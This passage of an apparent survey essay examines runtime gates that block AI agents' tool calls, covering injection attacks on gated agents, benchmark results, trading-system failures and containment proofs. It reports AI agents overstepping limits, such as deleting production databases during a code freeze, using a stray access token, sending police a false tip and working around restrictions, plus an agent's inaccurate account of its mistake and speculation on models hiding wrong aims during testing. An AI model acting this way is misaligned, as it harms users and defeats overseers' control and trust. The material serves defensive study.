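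They differ only after a block. Agent A causes no further trouble, while agent B proposes a new violation with probability $p$. A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first action of both agents, since it can't tell which first actions are violations. It can then leave A alone, but it has to block B's second action too. The expected number of permitted actions that the gate blocks is therefore

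$$F_A(0) = 1-q, \qquad F_B(0) = (1-q) + (1-p),$$

where the zero stands for the tolerated risk. If $q$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.5, the gate wrongly blocks 0.9 actions per run with A and 1.4 with B.

A firm can't tell which of these agents it has from logs recorded without the gate, because the agents' logs are the same. It has to run the agent with the gate on. Google's trial period without enforcement can show which action the gate would block first, as can replaying finished runs, which Sistla and colleagues did, but neither method can show what the agent would have done next.

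A gate can also use its own refusals to decide on later proposals. In a two-step example with invented probabilities, Ray supposes that the agent makes a second proposal after a block, and that the judge always gives this second proposal the same score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked proposal that looked risky, but only 2% of the time after one that looked safe. With a 5% limit on the chance of an unsafe run, a gate that uses its record of what it blocked stops an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

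### Attacks with and without a gate

Ray then tested real gates on a running agent. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5 7B, worked through AgentDojo's tasks while exposed to injected text meant to redirect it. Ray ran 949 episodes with no gate and 949 with each of two gates, which dropped any tool call that a judging model scored above a threshold.

| | No gate | Gate with a 7B judge | Gate with a 3B judge |
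|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| User's task completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge stopped nearly all the attacks, mostly because it blocked nearly everything. It also had a lower threshold than the gate with the 7B judge, so the table doesn't show that smaller judges are stricter. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The gate with the 7B judge had little effect on task success, but its apparent effect on attacks could be due to chance.

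Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks where attacks could succeed and compared them one by one. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that blocking one action sent the agent down a different path, which ended in a different attack.

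That probably happens, but the five cases are weak evidence for it. The ungated agent fell for 45 attacks the first time it ran these 389 episodes and 38 the second time, so at least seven outcomes changed without a gate. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 22 cases. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many such reversals to expect by chance.

### Refusals that rescue the task

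In Ray's test the gates made the agent less useful, or at best left it about the same. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found the opposite. It used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy and passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones that the policy forbids. If the agent asks to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify, the tool cancels it, and the agent may report success. Silent failures of this kind made up 78% of the failures by the weaker model tested.

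Reddy and colleagues added four checks, written as ordinary code, that read the database before each change. They block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read. The agent gets a reason for each refusal and can try something else.

| Agent | Trials per condition | Success without checks | Success with checks |
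|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The improvement came mainly from tasks where a check blocked something. In those tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, because nobody repeated it and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Both models are well behind today's best, which may make fewer such mistakes.

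The refusal helps because the agent learns of an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed and corrupted the records. A gate adds little where the agent already gets that signal. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the shop's own tools reject many forbidden requests, and the success rate was 57.8% with extra checks and 62.5% without them. That difference is within the noise, and a bug in the checks accounts for much of it.

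The quality of the check matters at least as much. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, was right every time, and produced most of the improvement. The baggage check was right in 2 of 42 cases. Even after a correct refusal, the agent may not recover. On one task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same refusal and failed all five trials.

These checks also let the action through if the checking code crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid wrongly blocking more actions, which is reasonable in an experiment about task success. A payment gate should instead run nothing when its check crashes, as Fatmi's gate does, because otherwise a bug that crashes the check would let a payment through unchecked.

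### One chance to recover

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) examines what agents do immediately after a refusal. Five small open models worked on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, in which retrieved text told the agent to do something outside its task. Across all the runs, the models chose a forbidden action 2,054 times. Of these actions, 1,649 went through with unrestricted credentials, and none did when credentials were limited to the actions and resources the task needed. Each model then got one more decision.

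The share of these second decisions that counted as a "safe continuation" ranged from 53.9% for Mistral 7B (83 of 154) to 100% for Qwen3 4B (113 of 113). Three of the five models were above 90%. No harmful action ran after a denial, but this is stronger evidence about the credentials than about the models, because the same limits applied to the second request. Some of the unsafe or failed continuations were malformed output rather than renewed attempts to break the rules.

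"Safe continuation" is also a generous measure, because it counts any permitted action that worked and any decision to stop using tools, whether or not the user got a correct answer. An agent that always gave up immediately would score 100%. Since each model made only one decision after being refused, the experiment can't show how an agent behaves after repeated refusals.

### Explaining the refusal

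The gate's designers have to decide how much to tell the agent when a call is refused. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare denial, which tells the agent only that the call didn't run, with one that names the broken rule and adds a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Five Qwen models each ran 278 episodes of τ²-bench under each condition.

| | No gate | Bare denial | Explained denial |
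|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 | 48 |

With explanations, the agents made fewer repeated calls, and the share of denied actions that eventually went ahead after the agent met the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is still low, but many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead. The two-point difference in completed tasks could be due to chance.

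Unlike Reddy and colleagues' checks, this gate didn't raise success above the ungated level, probably because fewer episodes needed correction. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden changes in only 28 of the 1,390 ungated episodes, whereas Reddy and colleagues' checks fired in a third of GPT-4o mini's trials.

Explanations may matter more when a task is partly legitimate, as with an ordinary invoice that contains an injected instruction. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained to answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update", where "update" tells the agent which part of its plan to drop and which to keep. With Qwen3-32B as the agent and attacks hidden in tool results, the agent completed 61.6% of users' tasks under the new judge, and 6.1% of attacks succeeded. Under an earlier guard that gave only a generic hint, it completed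 16.0% of tasks, and 10.2% of attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the new judge cut successful attacks from 27.4% to 11.4% but barely changed task completion, which was already 70.4% with no guard. Stronger agents seem to need less help finding the legitimate part of a task.

A model with wrong aims can use explanations of refusals to learn where the policy's limits are, so Guerin and Guerin's system reports only that a step failed. A compromise is to explain the refusal but leave out confidential facts. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) does this in a simulated negotiation, where a seller agent gets feedback on a rejected message and one chance to revise it, but the feedback omits the buyer's price limit.

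How useful secrecy is depends on the kind of rule. A gate enforces the £5,000 cap whatever the model proposes, even if the model has read the whole policy, so explaining the cap doesn't reduce safety. A judge makes mistakes, and detailed explanations could reveal where it makes them. A terse reply makes more sense there, although the agent still learns from a bare refusal that this particular action is forbidden.

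Concealing the refusal altogether would be worse. If the gate drops the £1,500 payment and reports success, the agent may well tell Harlow that the money is on its way.

### Substituting a safe action

The gate can also change the request into one that the policy allows. Sankar and colleagues built a program that searches for a small edit to a denied call and proves that the policy permits the result. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to a wrong value in the request, and the program found a permitted edit for 88 of those, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits redirected a refund to the original payment method. The program ran only on recordings, so no agent received an edited call.

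In the recordings, the agent completed the task in 16 of the 22 cases where it later made the same correction by itself, and in 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but agents that find the right correction are probably doing better in other ways too, so giving the correction to a struggling agent might help less than these figures suggest.

The proof covers the policy, but it covers the user's wishes only as far as somebody has specified which edits are acceptable. After the gate blocks the £1,500 payment to Harlow, the closest permitted amount is £1,260. Paying that would leave the manager with invoice records to sort out, so waiting a day would probably be better. A substitute is safest when the gate offers it to the agent or the manager as a suggestion.

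### Tasks stopped halfway

A refusal can do harm even when it is correct, because the agent may already have carried out half of a task. Suppose the agent is moving an order for oak from Harlow to a cheaper supplier. It emails Harlow to cancel, which the policy allows. When it then tries to email the new supplier, the gate correctly refuses because the supplier isn't on the approved list, and the firm is left without an order for oak.

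An agent's next actions can add to the damage. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which agents wrote programs to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment services. Sometimes a program failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent rewrote it and carried on. The researchers could confirm such changes and judge the outcome in 143 cases, and in 30 of these the agent then did further harm. Adjusted for the sampling method, the rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

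In 20 of the 30 cases the agent did something twice. In the others it deleted things the user wanted to keep, such as the contents of a shopping cart, or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The harm remained at the end of all 30 runs. These interruptions came from errors in the agents' code, not from a gate, and most of the cases involve older or smaller models. An agent that receives a clear refusal knows which action didn't run, so it may recover better.

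Tong and colleagues' guarantee against paying twice holds only if the bank recognises a repeated request. In a pilot with 17 episodes, Trofimov and Novikov asked the model to label each operation so that the system could catch repeats. This made no detectable difference, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it tried again. The control plane should therefore assign the labels itself. It can't refuse every request that resembles an earlier one, because some tasks require the same action twice.

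Delaying a task's effects can prevent it from being left half-finished. *Cordon* (2026) treats the whole task as one transaction and holds back irreversible actions until it can check them together. It could hold the cancellation to Harlow until it had checked whether the new order was allowed. As with Ligatti and colleagues' monitors, this stops working once the agent needs a reply to continue.

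The alternative is to undo what has already happened. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each action together with a way to reverse it, and works backwards through the log when the agent can't finish. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the reversing action can itself fail. Harlow may have sold the oak to somebody else by the time the agent asks for it back. Many effects outside the firm can't be undone. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

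Ending the run is the surest way to stop an agent that keeps proposing violations, but it therefore carries a risk. If the control plane stops the agent straight after refusing the new order, the agent can't ask Harlow to reinstate the old one.

Existing systems tend to end a run in stages. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that gives the agent feedback and a limited number of retries. If these fail, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. Claude Code works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a block first redirects the agent to another approach, and repeated blocks lead to a permission request to the user. Anthropic says the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The alert should also list what the agent has already done. A manager who sees only a request to email an unapproved supplier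 will probably refuse it, not knowing that the agent has cancelled the oak.

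## What do failures of gated automation in trading and software show?

Brokers put gates in front of automated decisions long before language models could use tools. When one of those gates fails badly, a regulator may publish a nearly minute-by-minute account. The bad orders came from an ordinary program at Knight Capital and from a trader's typing error at Citigroup. Both cases are still relevant to agents, because a gate has to handle a bad order whatever its origin. The public record on AI agents is newer and much thinner, and often depends on what one company or one angry customer chose to post.

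### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a program called SMARS, which took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original.

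SMARS contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop when the customer's order was full. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached that server with the switch on. Power Peg ran without its counter and kept sending orders, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

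Those 212 orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have stopped very little. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had gates in the systems that received customers' orders, which checked the orders for errors before passing them to SMARS. The 212 orders were genuine, so they presumably passed. But the fault occurred after those checks, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. SMARS had a price limit, but it didn't cover orders that, like these, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. In an agent's control plane, the equivalent would be a gate that approves a correct payload and a faulty adapter that then turns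 it into something else.

The harm was also cumulative, and Knight had already written down a limit that might have contained it. Its software put the unexplained shares into a holding account with a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control connected that limit to the sending of orders. On average, Knight was adding about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so a gate that enforced the limit would have stopped SMARS almost at once. (It might also have stopped SMARS on some ordinary days, since the account held several kinds of positions.)

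That left the staff, whose screen displayed positions but not the limits on them, raised no alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident, and they searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

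US regulators had already required the kind of gate that Knight lacked. Under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to do two things:

- They must prevent orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- They must prevent erroneous orders, by rejecting those that exceed limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates.

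The total limits and the check for duplicates need a gate that keeps a record of earlier orders. Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically, and the SEC found that this broke the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the rule.

Before the losses, Knight's compliance review had concluded that the firm met the rule. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They didn't ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, and no test of the existing gates could have shown that one was missing. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

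### Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the wrong one. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the software prepared a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, followed the basket through the firm's controls in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

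| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks, which a trader can't override | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

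The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but they checked each order separately. Each order could be worth up to $2 billion, so 349 orders could have totalled $698 billion without breaking that limit. London's only block on the basket's total value was a soft one, set at $100 million, which a trader could override. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on the total in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket.

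That must be right, since $444 billion is far more than $4 billion. But a $4 billion limit would still allow a mistake 69 times the size of the intended sale. Citigroup adopted this limit in London after the incident and cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million, which should catch more of the smaller errors.

Citigroup had another hard block, which stopped any order that exceeded 95% of the stock's average daily trading volume. It applied to orders sent directly to an exchange or outside broker, but not to orders sent through Citigroup's trading algorithms, which was the route the trader used. According to the FCA, this block would also have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

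The soft blocks did produce warnings. The trader got 711 messages in a single window that showed only 18 at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large banks and investment firms, counts 65 of them as hard blocks in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader could override the other 646 with one click, without scrolling down to read them, and did so. This looks like an extreme case of approval fatigue, although the trader had also received bad information.

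Before seeing the warnings, the trader had checked the basket's value in a field that normally displays it. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus 1, and the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Because of the missing data, the warning about the basket's total value displayed a message that the total could not be found, and the trader could override it like the others. A gate that can't calculate the number it has to check should block the action, as Fatmi's gate does when it can't find its policy. A final confirmation box displayed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked OK.

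One of the later controls suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff weakened it by raising its threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident, during which the control suspended only eight orders.

Apart from the suspensions, the slow pace of selling did the most to limit the damage. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day, so after 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. At 09:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position on a separate risk screen, and at 09:10, after several attempts, cancelled the basket. Slowing an agent down would give people a similar chance to step in, but only if someone is watching. Citigroup had two teams assigned to monitoring. One failed to escalate 284 alerts about unusually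 large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time and never testing an order's path through all of them. It also described earlier incidents, including one in 2018 where a correct refusal left a task half done. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and bought 2 million shares, but they didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The purchase had pushed the share price up, and when the price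 fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the app's production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by NDTV and wrote that it "should never be possible".

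Lemkin had stated the freeze in instructions to the model, and apparently nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent had permission to change the production database while doing development work, so the software allowed much more than Lemkin's instructions did. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. With the databases separated, a freeze on production no longer depends on whether the model obeys it.

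The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. This was wrong, and he recovered the data. An agent's account of its own mistake is a poor guide to what can be repaired, and probably to the cause as well. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but the model produced those words afterwards, in answer to Lemkin's questions, and they may be unrelated to what caused the deletion.

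PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a similar failure in April 2026. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) summarises an account by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's live data from the cloud provider Railway. The token was valid and had broad permissions, so Railway carried out the request, which would never have passed through a gate on the agent's official tools.

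The agent asked Railway to delete one storage volume, but the call also wiped that volume's backups. A manager who saw only the request could reasonably have assumed that the backups were safe. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Railway later restored the data, and Particle News reports that it used off-site disaster backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes how Railway also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes final. The delay is a good control because nobody has to recognise a bad request when it arrives. Every deletion is reversible for two days, including those that an authorised person requests by mistake. But a delay works only for effects that the provider can postpone, and Knight couldn't have waited 48 hours before trading.

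### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page with a form for witnesses. Anthropic disclosed the case, without naming the police force, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

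Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the main passages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions".

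This is a clear case of a mis-specified policy, although the policy was only a set of instructions that no gate enforced. The instructions listed forbidden actions, and the list had a gap. Default deny would have prevented the tip, since nobody would have thought to permit sending messages to the police. It would also have blocked many of the harmless tasks the test was meant to cover, because almost everything people do on the web, including searching, uses forms.

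An ordinary gate could have blocked all forms, or all forms on police websites, but it couldn't have detected that the statement was false. A judge might have detected this fairly easily, because a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. The judge would have needed to check who was making the statement as well as whether the words looked harmless.

Luck stopped the tip. The police found it in their records marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. They learned about it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic then turned off live internet access for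 all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

Anthropic says all the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. Most involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The persistence cases are evidence from outside the laboratory that some agents behave like Ray's agent B, which proposes a new violation after one is blocked, but they don't show how often this happens.

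### Why no failure rate follows

Published incidents can't show what share of harmful actions gates miss in real use. News reports and regulators' notices reveal some of the misses but almost none of the correct blocks, because companies rarely announce that a gate stopped a harmful payment or a database deletion. Suppose a gate is known to have let through ten harmful actions. If it blocked 90 others, it missed 10%, but if it blocked 99,990, it missed 0.01%.

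The Citigroup notices are a partial exception, since they report that hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders. But the regulators published that figure only because other orders got through. If London had had New York's block on the total, the trader would probably have retyped the number, and the regulators would not have published any notices.

Even the misses are hard to count, because the people affected may not notice them. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic, the two organisations it could reach had not detected the activity.

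Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for further cases. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

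Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million records searched would give a rate that means very little. The search covered many kinds of records, and many came from runs in which the model may have had no chance to reach an outside system. A model also reviewed the records, and it may have missed some cases. A company that searched less thoroughly would have found fewer incidents and might have looked safer.

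The record is also skewed toward incidents that owners publicize. Lemkin and Crane both posted about their losses on X, but an owner who quietly restored a backup would have left no public trace. Even public incidents aren't always recorded accurately. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent, although he got the data back.

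Mandatory reporting would help with some of this. The White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Such reports should give a better count of known failures, but they won't include failures that nobody has noticed and may not include harms that a gate prevented. Companies could also publish their gates' refusals, but somebody would have to check which were correct, because the log records a prevented theft and a blocked payment to an honest supplier in the same way.

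## Could a gate prevent a catastrophe with an untrustworthy model behind it?

Since we can't wait for a few catastrophes to happen to measure how often gates fail to stop them, we can instead work out the most harm a model could do behind a gate that worked perfectly.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, take this approach with PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building agents. They represent the model as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action on the framework's list at any time. Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker, then checks that the framework emits only permitted events, whatever sequence of actions the model returns. Like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, this guarantee doesn't depend on the model's character, but Moon and Varshney's proofs are about existing software and are machine-checked.

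The guarantee still needs Anderson's "always invoked" condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, and the proof doesn't cover the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and gave programs powers they shouldn't have had. A model that could find such a flaw might get around the gate even if every line of the gate's code had been proved correct.

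Suppose that all the assumptions hold anyway. Let $P$ be the set of traces that the policy permits, $p(x)$ the probability that the model produces trace $x$, and $H(x)$ the most harm that could follow from $x$, whatever other people and machines do next. Then

$$\sum_{x \in P} p(x)\,H(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in P} H(x).$$

The right-hand side is the harm from the worst trace the policy permits, and no model can cause more harm than that. The left-hand side is a ceiling on the expected harm, and it depends on which permitted traces the model tends to choose.

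If the furniture maker has 40 approved suppliers, the daily cap of £5,000 each still lets the agent pay out £200,000 in one day for invoices that don't exist. For simplicity, suppose that each day the firm loses either nothing or the full £200,000. With the same gate and the same worst case, a model that causes this loss by mistake on one day in 10,000 costs the firm £20 a day on average, while a model that causes it on purpose whenever it can costs £200,000 a day.

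Testing may not distinguish the two models. The model that would cause a loss by mistake has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test days without one, and the model that would cause a loss deliberately can avoid doing so throughout the test if it recognises that it is being tested.

A firm could reasonably accept a loss of £20 a day. But if the worst permitted trace killed a million people, a daily chance of one in 10,000 would add up to 3.6% over a year, and nobody should accept that risk even from a well-meaning model. The worst case also grows with the number of deployments. If 10,000 firms ran the same model under similar policies, their gates would together permit a loss of £2 billion in a day. Mohammadi's purchasing agents exceeded their owner's limit only because they all reacted to the same price alert, and copies of a model with wrong aims might coordinate just as easily.

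To rule out a catastrophe whatever the model does, the policy must therefore block every sequence of actions that leads to one. Engineers have managed this for some machines.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

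*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list, but only through an interface that prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list always comes out sorted, even if a person does the rearranging in place of the fast program.

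There is often no quick way to check whether a command to an aircraft is the right one. Simplex checks something weaker, which is whether the aircraft would still be in a state from which a simple, verified controller could recover. Let $R$ be the set of these recoverable states. If $s$ is the current state, $u$ is the proposed command, and $F(s,u)$ contains every state that might result before the simple controller could take over, the monitor allows $u$ only if

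$$F(s,u) \subseteq R.$$

The aircraft starts in $R$, and every allowed command keeps it there. When a command fails the test, the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The complex controller therefore can't cause a crash, whatever commands it issues.

Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the 2001 paper, attributes the reliability to a simple and reliable core, not to having two different designs. A second language model would therefore be a poor backup.

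*Shields* apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank cheaply. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

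Opening the valve at 98 litres breaks none of these rules at that moment. But three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, and by then it is too late to close the valve, so the shield blocks any attempt to open it above 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. They work out the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks only those actions of the learning program that might lead out of these states.

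The shield needs an accurate description of the tank. If the inflow could really reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues proved safety only for environments that match the description, so their proof doesn't cover that tank.

Simplex and shields both depend on four conditions:

- Somebody has a model of how the system behaves that covers everything it might really do.
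- The monitor can observe the state of the system.
- There is a fallback that is safe from the current state.
- There is enough time to switch to the fallback before harm becomes unavoidable.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes the practical difficulty that someone has to design a new switching rule for each use.

Learned controllers cannot yet be fully verified, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), but recent work shows that these methods can handle them. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found that Simplex kept a mobile robot safe both when they injected faults and when the main controller was a program trained to imitate examples. However, if engineers can certify only a small recoverable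 region, the backup takes over even when the main controller would have done fine. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by switching between several backups.

The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model of the environment automatically, so users don't have to write or even read it. This works because the environments are small grid worlds, such as a slippery path beside lava, and the software that runs them already contains their rules. No such software exists for a company's inbox. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach from control to perception, where a learned component has to recognise what is around a vehicle. That is a messier problem, but still far from judging what will follow from an email.

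### Four large-scale harms

**An irreversible command to critical infrastructure.** Suppose an agent that helps run a dam proposes to open all its floodgates, which would flood the town below. The conditions hold quite well here because engineers understand how water flows, sensors measure the level, and the flood takes time to build. A shield could refuse the command whatever reason the model gave. But keeping the floodgates closed is dangerous in a storm, so the fallback needs to be a simple backup controller that can operate them, just as a self-driving car needs one that can bring it to a stop.

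The shield could still fail if the model can alter the sensor readings or reach the dam by another route, as PocketOS's agent reached the database with a stray access token. It is therefore better to put the shield at the dam than in the agent's control plane, so that it checks every command from any person or program.

**An order for dangerous biological material.** The furniture maker's gate blocks any order for DNA because nothing in the policy permits one, but a biology laboratory's agent may need to order DNA every week. Three of the conditions are easy to meet, because the order contains the whole sequence, refusing it is safe, and a day's delay rarely matters. Identifying dangerous sequences is the hard part.

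*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) counts synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the "low-hanging fruit". That seems right for known pathogens, since a program can check each order against a list. A new sequence is much harder to screen, because somebody has to predict what it would do in a human body. A gate at the synthesis company, like the one at the dam, also covers customers who have no control plane. But each company sees only its own orders, so an order split among several companies raises the same problem as the purchasing agents did, and the solution would again be a shared record.

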